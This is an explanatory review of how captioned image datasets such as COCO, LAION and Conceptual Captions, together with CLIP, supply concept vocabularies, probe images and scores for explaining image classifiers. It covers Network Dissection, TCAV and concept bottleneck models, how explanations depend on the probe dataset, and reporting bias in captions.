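# Captioned image datasets as a source of concepts for explaining image classifiers

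## What a concept-based explanation takes from a dataset

A captioned image dataset is a collection of pictures, each with text that an annotator wrote or a program copied from a web page. Researchers built the large ones to train systems that describe pictures or search for them. People who study how neural networks work internally now also use them as a source of words and test images for explaining image classifiers. An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "kitchen". It contains layers of neurons, units that each produce a number, called an activation, for every picture. The number alone doesn't show what the neuron responds to. Concept-based explanations attach words to these numbers or to the classifier's final answer. A concept here is any property of images that people can name, such as an object, a part, a colour, a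 texture or a scene.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a scene classifier that labels a photograph "bedroom". The explanation is a list of 37 weighted concepts, including "bed" (+4.2), "coffee-table" (−1.5), "sky" (+1.3) and "sofa" (−1.3), down to "flower" (−0.1). The score for the class is the sum of the weights of the concepts present in the photograph. To find such weights, the researchers run the classifier on images that people have already labelled with concepts, then fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the classifier's output from those labels alone.

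Most of the weights look sensible. The one for "sky" is odd, and may be related to windows, since "windowpane" also counts in favour. But the regression shows only which labels went with which answers, and the classifier itself contains no list of 37 words. "Bed" is in the explanation because an annotator had labelled beds. If nobody had, its weight would probably have gone to another labelled object that often appears beside beds. A method's concept vocabulary is the list of words it may use in its explanations. The probe dataset is the set of images that researchers run through the finished classifier, usually different from the images used to train it. The choice of each affects the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the same classifier gets a different explanation when the probe dataset changes.

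### Three ways of tying words to a classifier

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, put labels on single neurons. In the convolutional networks they studied, a neuron produces a coarse grid of activations, one for each location in the picture. Their probe dataset is Broden, which they merged from five existing labelled collections and which covers about 1,200 concepts. For each neuron $k$ they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across all of Broden. The area above that level, enlarged to the size of image $x$, is the neuron's active region $M_k(x)$. Broden also has the region $L_c(x)$ that carries the label for concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union of the two:

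$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, with each count summed over the images. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept when the score exceeds 0.04, and name it after its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Changing the threshold changes how many neurons count as detectors, though they report that the ranking of networks remains stable.

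Bau and colleagues also checked the names with human raters, using only neurons that people had found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, and they attribute the 37% to Broden's limited supply of colour and texture concepts. The method gave the name "crosswalk" to one neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines". They also note that a neuron cannot score well if it responds to something absent from Broden.

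TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, concerns a whole class and not a neuron. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use it to measure, for instance, how much stripes matter to the class "zebra". An analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, records the activations that both produce in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector $v$ at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector. If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on image $x$, and $h$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into a zebra score, the sensitivity of that score to stripes is

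$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

A positive value means that nudging the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive value. Any set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

TCAV has no fixed set of concepts, so the analyst can test any concept for which pictures exist. Some of the experiments used about 30 pictures from a search engine. But the vector reflects whatever those pictures have in common. For example, Kim and colleagues learned a vector for "CEO" from photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and when they used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes.

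A concept bottleneck model predicts from a fixed set of concepts, so its explanations can use only those concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network $g$ that scores an image $x$ for each concept, and a second function $f$ that predicts the class from those scores alone, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. A user can correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes. On their bird photographs, the best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network, getting the species wrong 19.9% of the time compared with 17.5%. For knee x-rays, they started with 18 clinical concepts and dropped eight because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. Cysts were among the eight, so the model's explanations cannot include them.

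### What hand labelling costs

All of these methods need someone to decide which pictures contain the concept. Network Dissection also needs outlines for most of its concepts, and these are slow to draw. COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, has 2.5 million outlined objects. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), every thousand outlines took more than 22 hours of paid work, which comes to over 55,000 hours for the set. Finding and marking the objects beforehand took about another 10,000 hours.

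The labels also reflect the habits of whoever made them. Broden takes its scene labels and many of its object and part labels from ADE20K, which a single expert annotated. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) describes a check in which two outsiders with labelling experience labelled 20 of the same images. One disagreed with the expert on 58.5% of the pixels and the other on 75%. Much of the difference came from objects that the outsiders did not label. They outlined an average of 16 segments per image, compared with the expert's 29.

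CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Each label came from one crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds, and workers disagreed on details such as whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, all crows are given that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, leaving the 112 that later work commonly uses.

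According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, Broden and CUB were nearly the only datasets with concept labels to choose from in 2022. The supply has grown slowly since then. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) tests its method on six datasets with labelled concept regions, the smallest of which, MonuMAI, has 1,058 training images. Many standard image datasets have no concept labels. For CIFAR-10, a popular set of small pictures in ten classes, *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) had to use concepts from an automatic procedure.

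### Pictures that come with text

Captions are a way around the shortage of outlined images, because a sentence is quicker to write than a set of outlines and the web already has billions of captions. Four captioned datasets show how widely captions vary in the care taken to write them.

| Dataset | Size | Origin of the text | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Captions (2015) | 1.03 million captions, about 164,000 photographs | Paid workers following instructions | Low |
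| SBU (2011) | 1 million photographs, one caption each | Flickr users describing their own photographs | High: many remarks about things outside the picture |
| Conceptual Captions (2018) | 3.3 million pairs | Web pages, with software rewriting the text | Moderate, after very strict filtering |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 413 million pairs | Web pages, text left as found | High |

For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) told workers to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and not to give people proper names. Most photographs have five captions from different people, so comparing them shows which words people agree on. Someone looking at an elephant will very likely write "elephant", but it is much harder to predict whether they will write "bright".

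Flickr users wrote their captions without instructions. *Im2Text* (Ordonez, Kulkarni and Berg, 2011) kept captions of a suitable length that had at least two words from its lists of visual terms and at least one preposition, on the assumption that words like "on" and "under" signal a description of something visible. Many personal stories still passed the filter. One caption, on a photograph of a car, recounts how rescuers took off the roof and moved the writer to an ambulance.

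Conceptual Captions draws on alt-text, the description a web author can attach to an image for readers who cannot see it. Sharma and Soricut (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, began with over 5 billion candidate images and rejected 99.94% of them. One filter required some overlap between the text and the output of existing image classifiers. Their software also replaced names with general words, so a former Miss World on the red carpet became "actor on the red carpet". A final step, described in Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, kept only the kinds of thing mentioned more than 100 times, which left about 16,000 and excluded "baguette" and "bridle". Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*, later relaxed the filters and got 12 million pairs.

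For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) collected alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and did not edit the wording. They discarded texts of fewer than five characters and very small image files. They also used CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits a picture, and dropped every pair that scored below a threshold.

### How CLIP scores a word against a picture

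CLIP is the best-known image-text model, and most attempts to explain classifiers with captions depend on it or a similar model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many visual concepts, the researchers searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

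CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector $u$, the other turns a text into a vector $w$ of the same length, and these vectors are the embeddings of the image and the text. Cosine similarity measures how nearly they point the same way:

$$\cos(u,w)=\frac{u\cdot w}{\|u\|\,\|w\|}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. In training, CLIP receives a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$, which makes $N^2$ numbers. Only $N$ of them belong to true pairs. For each image the training procedure minimises

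$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is an adjustable constant, and it does the same for each text against all the images. The loss falls when the true pair's similarity rises and the others drop. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch sets the true pairs against more than a billion false ones.

After training, the model scores a word against a picture by taking the cosine of their embeddings, so no annotator has to label that word in any image. Radford and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures by comparing each one with the names of the classes. They matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

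The cosine is better for ranking words than for deciding whether a concept is present. Schuhmann and colleagues set the LAION threshold at 0.3 after looking at examples, and there is no mathematical reason for that particular number. Some concept bottleneck models nevertheless use the cosine directly as the concept score. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares a bottleneck trained on human labels with one trained on labels from CLIP similarity, using 25 bird species from CUB and a set of skin images. Correcting all the concepts by hand raised the accuracy of the human-labelled models by 14.8 points on one dataset and 31.0 on the other, but lowered that of the CLIP-labelled models by 0.9 and 40.3 points. The bird results come from a single training run, but the pattern suggests that CLIP's scores can help to predict a class without measuring the concepts they are named after. CLIP is known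 to be weak on skin lesions, where *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes its embeddings as poor at telling concepts apart. Human labels can also be wrong, and *Hide and Seek* (2026) traced an apparent failure of SigLIP, another image-text model, to incorrect concept annotations.

### The three roles of a captioned dataset

Network Dissection uses the Broden dataset for its concept words, its images and the links between them, all of which people compiled by hand. A captioned dataset can supply any of the three separately.

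A method can build its vocabulary from frequent words or phrases in the captions. It can use the images as probes, which researchers run through the classifier to see which ones activate a neuron or raise a class's score. The image-caption pairs can also be used to train the image-text model that scores how well each word fits each image. A method can combine sources, for example by taking words from Conceptual Captions, probe images from ImageNet and scores from CLIP.

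The training role is the easiest to overlook, because a dataset used for training shapes the explanation even if none of its captions or pictures appear there. The dataset may also be impossible to inspect. OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, and most replications use the LAION datasets instead, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). *LAION-5B* (2022), the successor to LAION-400M, provides 5.85 billion pairs and reports a successful replication of CLIP with them.

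Those pairs are open to inspection, but the original CLIP helped select them. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how curators gather raw pairs (about 50 billion for LAION-5B), score them with OpenAI's CLIP and discard those with low scores. A new CLIP is then trained on the rest. If the original CLIP fails to connect a word with its pictures, many of those pairs are left out of the new dataset. The concept will then be scarce in the vocabulary, the probe images and the image-text model if all three come from LAION.

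## One classifier explained with two different probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how far an explanation depends on its probe dataset by keeping the classifier fixed and changing the images. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene classes of the Places365 dataset. They explained it once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both of which belong to Broden and have labels for objects and their parts. They used 60% of each dataset to fit the explanations and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They compared the two datasets using three explanation methods: a logistic regression on the concept labels (like the one behind the "bedroom" example), Network Dissection, and TCAV.

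### Different images, different explanations

For the regression, they compared the concepts with the largest weights for ten randomly chosen scene classes. Four of the ten are below.

| Scene class | Top concepts with ADE20K | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
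| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The two hockey-arena lists have nothing in common, and the corn-field lists share only "sky". An engineer who had only the Pascal version might suspect that the classifier had learned to associate dogs with corn fields, and check its training data for a fault. The ADE20K version would give no reason to suspect this. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the images and their labels.

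Network Dissection named 123 neurons with both datasets. Of these, 60 got very different names according to the main text, or 69 (more than half) according to the appendix. Neuron 239 is a "pool table" neuron with ADE20K and a "horse" neuron with Pascal. Neuron 257 changes from "tent" to "bus". Many of the others get the same name or a similar one, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so both names could be right. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored each of the 69 neurons for both of its names in both datasets. Only seven passed the 0.04 threshold for both names, and they concluded that neurons with mixed responses were not the cause. But the score itself makes this check weaker than it looks. A neuron's active region covers about 0.5% of the pixels in the probe dataset, and its overlap with a concept cannot exceed the area of that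 concept. If the concept covers a share $a$ of all pixels, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}\le\frac{a}{0.005}$$

A concept has to cover at least 0.02% of the pixels to reach a score of 0.04, so anything rarer fails the test whatever the neuron responds to. Neuron 239 scored zero for "pool table" in Pascal, but this could be because Pascal has hardly any pool tables.

For TCAV, they took 32 concepts that each appear in more than 1% of the images, and learned one vector per concept from each dataset. The vectors detect their concepts well. Given a random picture with the concept and a random one without it, the ADE20K vector scores the picture with the concept higher 92.0% of the time on average, and the Pascal vector 88.1%. Yet the two vectors for the same concept point in very different directions. The cosine similarities listed in the appendix average 0.087 (the main text gives 0.078). The highest is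 0.267, for "ceiling", and those for "rock", "sofa" and "plate" are slightly negative. Two random directions in this 512-dimensional layer typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so many of these pairs are barely more alike than chance.

An experiment in *Probing the Probes* suggests how two such different vectors can both find sofas. A vector can do well by responding to the surroundings in which a concept usually appears, and those surroundings differ from one dataset to another. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a vector to detect a concept, such as horses, and collected pictures without horses that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second vector to pick out those pictures, so it had no horse among its examples. Across 148 Broden concepts, these second vectors still detected the original concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary vectors and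 50% for guessing. The experiment used a different network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but the explanation probably applies here too.

### Base rates

The base rate of a concept is the share of images in a dataset that contain it. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. The portions used for fitting contain roughly 730 images with dogs in Pascal and 60 in ADE20K. The regression penalizes non-zero weights, so a concept is left out of the explanation unless it improves the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty. A concept present in 60 of almost 12,000 images can seldom do that, so "dog" had little chance of entering an ADE20K explanation.

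Base rates don't fully explain why the two datasets produce different explanations. Chairs are about as common in both (16.7% in ADE20K, 13.5% in Pascal), but "chair" is among the top concepts for the legislative chamber only with ADE20K. The pictures within a class also differ. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20K has pictures of whole bedrooms. Pascal's tree farm pictures have people in them, unlike ADE20K's.

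Swapping one real dataset for another changes all of these at once. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, isolated the effect of base rates with a toy classifier that separates plain red and green images from blue and white ones. They trained it with equal numbers of each colour, so "red" and "green" should matter equally. Then they changed only the mix of colours in the probe dataset. With red missing, most methods gave "red" the wrong importance, and a user would have concluded that green mattered more. With green missing, the error was reversed. Their method, U-ACE, attaches a margin of uncertainty to each importance score, and the margin became large for the missing colour.

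Some of the disagreement may come from how the explanation is defined rather than from the images. In a follow-up, *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept the scene classifier and the probe dataset fixed and changed only the mathematical goal of the explanation. When the explanation had to reproduce the classifier's full set of scores, the top concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow. When it had to reproduce only the winning class, they were cap, buffet and saucepan. Across the six variants tested, two variants typically shared only one of their top ten concepts for a given scene class. Explanations of this kind are therefore unstable even when the dataset stays the same. The follow-up also supports the point about base rates, because the method tended to select more common concepts when it worked directly from human labels.

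### How much of a classifier the probe images can explain

In their appendix, Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a probe dataset also limits how much of a classifier it can be used to explain. They recorded the scene classifier's predictions on the probe images. They then replaced its final layer, which turns the network's internal features into scene classes, with a new one trained only on the probe images to reproduce those predictions. The new layer matched the original classifier on 63.7% of images with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20K.

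The new layer could use all of the network's features, while a concept-based explanation has only the labelled concepts. If the new layer fails on a quarter of ADE20K images, a concept-based explanation will probably do no better. The original layer would have scored 100% by definition, so the new layer falls short because the probe images do not contain enough information to recover the original. For comparison, they ran the same test on Koh and colleagues' bird model with CUB, the dataset it was trained on, and got 89.3%.

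They call these figures strict upper bounds, but the figures are closer to estimates. Pascal is half the size of ADE20K, and about 6,000 training pictures spread over 365 classes leave few examples of each. Some of the 12-point gap between the two datasets could therefore come from the number of pictures rather than their content. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that neuron names become more accurate as the probe set grows from 100 pictures to 50,000. All of those pictures came from ImageNet, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger set of poorly suited pictures would help.

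### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

If a classifier recognises a bathroom by its bathtub, it must be able to recognise bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the concepts in explanations are easier to learn than the classes they explain. They fitted a linear detector for each concept using the internal features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

They measured average precision, which reaches 100% when a detector ranks every picture with the concept above every picture without it. An equally good detector gets a lower score when the concept or class is rarer, so they used a normalised version that treats every concept and class as equally rare. The median normalised score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In CUB, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

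It was still possible that explanations happened to use the easy concepts. They checked this with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that writes a class's score as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder. They looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten scene classes. Every class had at least one that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder:

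- toilet (39.9%)
- shower (18.8%)
- countertop (12.6%)
- bathtub (11.1%)
- screen door (9.6%)

If the network's features are better at identifying bathrooms than bathtubs, the classifier may well be using something that tends to occur with a bathtub, such as tiles or the general layout of the room. A reader of this explanation would instead assume that the classifier labels the room a bathroom because it detects the toilet and the bathtub.

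This evidence raises a doubt but doesn't settle the matter. Several unreliable cues can together give a reliable answer. The comparison is also uneven, because training adjusted the scene classifier's whole network to its classes, while each concept got only a linear detector on fixed features, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. Using features from a scene network instead made no significant difference, but that doesn't address the shortage of examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that being learnable is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. In their results, for example, the most learnable concept in the explanation of "indoor store" was "shanties", at 72.5%, which has no obvious connection to shops.

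### How many concepts people can use

Even a correct explanation is of little use if people can't follow it, so Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Three groups saw photographs with lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on the group, and marked which concepts were present. The interface used these marks to calculate scores for four scene classes, and the participants then guessed which class the classifier had chosen. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each class.

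| Explanation | Present concepts that people recognised | Correct class from people's marks or guesses | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, accuracy measures how often a participant's marks gave the highest score to the class the classifier had chosen. The researchers had selected photographs for which perfect marking would always lead to that class, so every error came from participants missing concepts or marking absent ones. Even so, participants were only 3 to 5 points more accurate with the concept lists than with the example pictures, and they took longer. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations between 22 and 30 points, so an advantage of this size could be chance.

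In the second part, participants saw how often explanations of each length matched the classifier, then chose the length they preferred. A third of them chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues based their limit of 32 on these preferences and the falling recognition rates.

Thirty-two concepts is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the researchers did not find the number at which people can no longer cope. Accuracy was almost the same with 8 concepts as with 32, and nobody did the recognition task with 64. The task with 32 was already so tiring that the researchers cut it from ten photographs to five. Most participants also knew little about machine learning. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list if it described the classifier better.

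### Other classifiers, and what captions could change

The experiments with swapped datasets used one scene classifier, but the same problem is more extreme in a bird classifier. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) explained the neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on CUB with short logical formulas, such as "cat AND white". With ADE20K as the probe dataset, the concepts that best fitted the neurons' strongest activations included "pool table" and "car". Neither concept helps to tell bird species apart, which is all the network was trained to do. But its neurons still produce activations for an image of a pool table, and the method labels them with the best-fitting concept available.

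Both probe datasets in the scene experiment were labelled by hand, so it did not test captions, but its results suggest that captions could supply missing words. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a neuron in a scene classifier that seems to respond to shop windows. ADE20K has no such label, and the explanation consisted of "trade name", "brand name" and similar concepts. They added the missing words to the list and used a segmentation model, which outlines whatever a given word describes, to find the new concepts in the images. The revised explanation fitted the neuron better. Captions written by many people are an obvious place to look for words that the designers of a label set did not think of.

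Adding concept names doesn't change the probe images. Piratla and colleagues repeated the swap between ADE20K and Pascal with a Places365 ResNet-18 and 730 concept names. They ranked the concepts by importance on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the important ones moved when the dataset changed. The average shift was 0.41 with human labels, and 0.32 and 0.33 with two methods that needed no labels because they used CLIP to score the concepts. That is a modest improvement, because two random orderings of the whole list would differ by about 0.33 on average (the comparison is rough, since the reported figures cover only important concepts). U-ACE, which also uses CLIP, reduced the shift to 0.19, partly by giving almost no importance to concepts that are rare or absent in the probe images. If those images contain few or no dogs, U-ACE avoids false claims about dogs, but it can't show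 whether dogs matter to the classifier.

Most captioned datasets come from the web, and a neuron's error rate on web pictures can differ from its rate on other datasets. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) named neurons in a scene classifier trained on ADE20K and measured how often they responded to pictures that did not fit the name. Two neurons named "building" were both active for 43% of Google Images results without buildings, but for only 11% of such pictures in ADE20K. Checking the "crosswalk" neurons only on web pictures would have made them look too reliable, because their error, counting only strong activations, was 1.5% on Google Images and 9.8% on ADE20K.

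### What later work did with the recommendations

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and keeping explanations under 32 concepts. They expected the length limit to be easy to adopt but the other two recommendations to be hard, because few datasets had concept labels.

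Later researchers have adopted shorter explanations. *UFO* allows 16 or 32 concepts, citing the human study. *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduces a measure of the average number of concepts a bottleneck model uses to predict a class, so that researchers can compare models at equal explanation length. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, count how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of a decision, and compare models at an average of five. Their ImageNet model has a vocabulary of 2,648 concepts, so explanations can be short even when the vocabulary is large. With an average of five concepts per decision, it classified 72.2% of pictures correctly, compared with 76.2% for the original network. Readability is one motive for these counts. Another is that a bottleneck model with enough concepts can reach high accuracy even when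 the concepts are random words, and limiting the number makes this harder.

Progress on matching the probe images to the training data has been slower. *UFO* still explains a Places365 classifier with ADE20K. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) offers Elements, a synthetic dataset from which researchers can build probe sets to their own specifications. It is useful for studying the methods but not for explaining a classifier of real photographs. La Rosa and Gilpin come closest to the recommendation. Because their segmentation model supplies the outlines, they could probe the bird classifier with photographs from CUB. They asked 100 people to rate how many of the concepts in an explanation were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The average was 1.51 for explanations from ADE20K and 4.30 for those from CUB. Some of this gain comes from the word list, which they had tailored to birds.

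De Santis and colleagues address learnability by starting from the classifier. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the classifier's activations as a combination of a few active features, and then use the language model GPT-4.1 to name each feature from example pictures. On CUB, their model ranked a picture with a concept above one without it 90% of the time, compared with 62% for a version of VLG-CBM whose concepts a language model had suggested. GPT-4.1 also supplied the labels for this test, so the result shows that the concepts are learnable and consistent, but not that their names are right. They also did not check whether each concept is easier to learn than the bird species it helps to explain, a check Ramaswamy and colleagues had asked for.

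## Which concepts captions contain and which they leave out

Captions can supply terms that ADE20K lacks, such as "shop window". But because captions are sentences, many of their words don't describe anything visible, and they also leave out much of what is in the image. Researchers who want a concept vocabulary from captions have to choose which words to keep, and several groups developed methods for this in 2014 and 2015, years before CLIP.

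### From captions to a list of concepts

*ConceptLearner* (Zhou, Jagadeesh and Piramuthu, 2014) started with 934,987 photographs from the SBU collection. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, broke each caption into pairs of grammatically linked words, such as "yellow flower" or "bridge over lake". The researchers kept the 7,437 pairs that occurred more than 50 times, or about once in 19,000 captions. Pairs preserve distinctions that single words lose, so "cat in basket" and "cat in tree", for example, became separate concepts.

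They then trained a detector for each phrase, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. The positive examples were the photographs whose captions contained the phrase, and the negative examples were a random sample of the rest. Both groups contain mistakes, since people mention things outside the picture and leave out things inside it. In NUS-WIDE, a collection of tagged photographs they also used, about half of the tags are wrong and about half of the correct ones are missing. To handle these mistakes, they repeatedly replaced the negative examples that a detector easily rejected with new ones, so training concentrated on the confusing cases.

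On 37 kinds of scene from another dataset, the caption-trained detectors reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for a classifier trained on labelled pictures. The researchers used the labelled pictures to choose the best detector for each scene, so the 60.0% depended partly on labels. The detectors did worse on "village", "hospital" and "wave", for which SBU has too few good examples.

ConceptLearner trains a detector for every frequent phrase, even if the pictures captioned with it have nothing in common. It also produces near-duplicates, such as "market-fruit", "market-local", "market-vegetable", "market-farmers" and "market-a" (a noun paired with its article), which were all predicted for one photograph. In an explanation limited to 32 concepts, these would take up five places and could split the weight of a single idea between them. Zhou and colleagues left merging such concepts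 to future work.

Sun, Gan and Nevatia (2015), in *Automatic Concept Discovery from Parallel Text and Visual Corpora*, added a test against the images and a way to group similar terms. They used 6,000 training photographs from Flickr 8k, each with five captions by paid workers. One of their example sentences, "a little boy is riding a white horse", shows how the procedure works:

1. **Parse.** The parser picks out single words such as "boy", "ride", "white" and "horse", and pairs such as "little boy", "white horse" and "ride horse". It reduces each word to its dictionary form, so "riding" counts as "ride".
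2. **Count.** A term stays if it occurs at least five times in the 30,000 training captions. This left 5,309 terms.
3. **Test against the images.** For each term, a simple classifier learns from half of the term's photographs and tries to pick out the other half from random ones. Terms with an average precision below 0.15 drop out, which left 2,877. "Ride horse" would probably pass, because its pictures look alike. "Ride" alone might fail, since people also ride bicycles and waves. In the published results "play" failed and "play tennis" passed.
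4. **Group.** The program merges terms that are similar in both appearance and meaning, which produced 1,200 concepts. "Ride horse" could end up with "horse", as "ride bull" did with "bull" and "rodeo".
5. **Train.** Each group gets one detector, trained on the photographs of all its terms.

The grouping step combines two similarity scores. The visual score $S_v$ is high when a classifier trained on one term's photographs also accepts the other's, and the semantic score $S_w$ is the cosine similarity between word vectors learned from Wikipedia. The combined score is

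$$S = S_v^{\lambda}\, S_w^{1-\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance, here 0.6. Either score alone gave odd results, putting "wedding" in a group with "church" or with "birthday".

Both added steps also lose information that an explanation might need. The image test rejected "cigar" and "chess", which are plainly visible but hard for the classifier to learn. It kept "kayak" and dropped "blue kayak". The grouping merged "jersey", "red jersey" and "orange jersey", so an explanation built on this list could not show that a classifier responds only to red jerseys. It also merged "German" with "German Shepherd", because the two always occurred together in the training captions.

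The list of 1,200 caption-based concepts was still more useful for tagging photographs than a standard set of labels, the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fifteen people compared tags from the two sets on COCO photographs. They preferred the caption-based tags for 64.1% of the photographs and the ImageNet tags for 22.9%. ImageNet lacks many everyday concepts and has narrow classes, such as individual dog breeds, where people may prefer a general word. But the list is limited to concepts in its source captions, and Sun and colleagues note that it omits giraffes, which COCO's captions mention.

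CLIP can measure how well words match an image that has no caption. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds a concept bottleneck model from common English words, taken from general word-frequency data. It combines nouns and adjectives into phrases such as "red apple". It then uses CLIP to compare the phrases with images from a pool of 200,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs, and keeps the phrases that most often rank among the five closest to an image. On ImageNet the model was 84.1% accurate, compared with 83.9% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features.

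This filter keeps concepts that CLIP associates with a picture, even if they aren't visible in it. The top three concepts for polar bears were "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal". Those for a finch called the brambling included "common bird", though a picture can't show that a bird is common. SpLiCE, which a later section covers, again takes its words from captions, using those in LAION.

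### What people don't mention

Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, trained a detector for each of the 1,000 most common words in COCO's captions, whatever their part of speech. Their system examines overlapping regions of a picture on a 12-by-12 grid. If $p_j$ is the probability that region $j$ matches the word, the score for the whole picture is

$$1-\prod_j (1-p_j)$$

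so one convincing region is enough. Average precision was 41.4% for nouns, 24.9% for adjectives and 20.7% for verbs, where random guessing would give between 2% and 2.5%. Individual words varied much more. "Polar" reached 94.6%, presumably because of polar bears, and "red" reached 66.4%, but "few" managed only 2.5% and "before" 1.0%.

Detectors trained on captions learn whether a person would write a word when describing an image. A "dog" detector therefore favours dogs that are the subject of the photograph over dogs in the background. Fang and colleagues count this as an advantage because they wanted to generate captions, but it is a drawback when explaining a classifier, which may well respond to the dog in the background.

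The difference between what a picture contains and what people say about it is called reporting bias. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a yellow scooter and a bunch of bananas. People describe the scooter as yellow, but they rarely mention the colour of the bananas, because bananas are usually yellow. A researcher who treats every picture without "yellow" in its caption as a non-yellow example will therefore mislabel the bananas. A concept vector trained on those examples would learn to distinguish yellow things whose colour people find worth mentioning from other yellow things.

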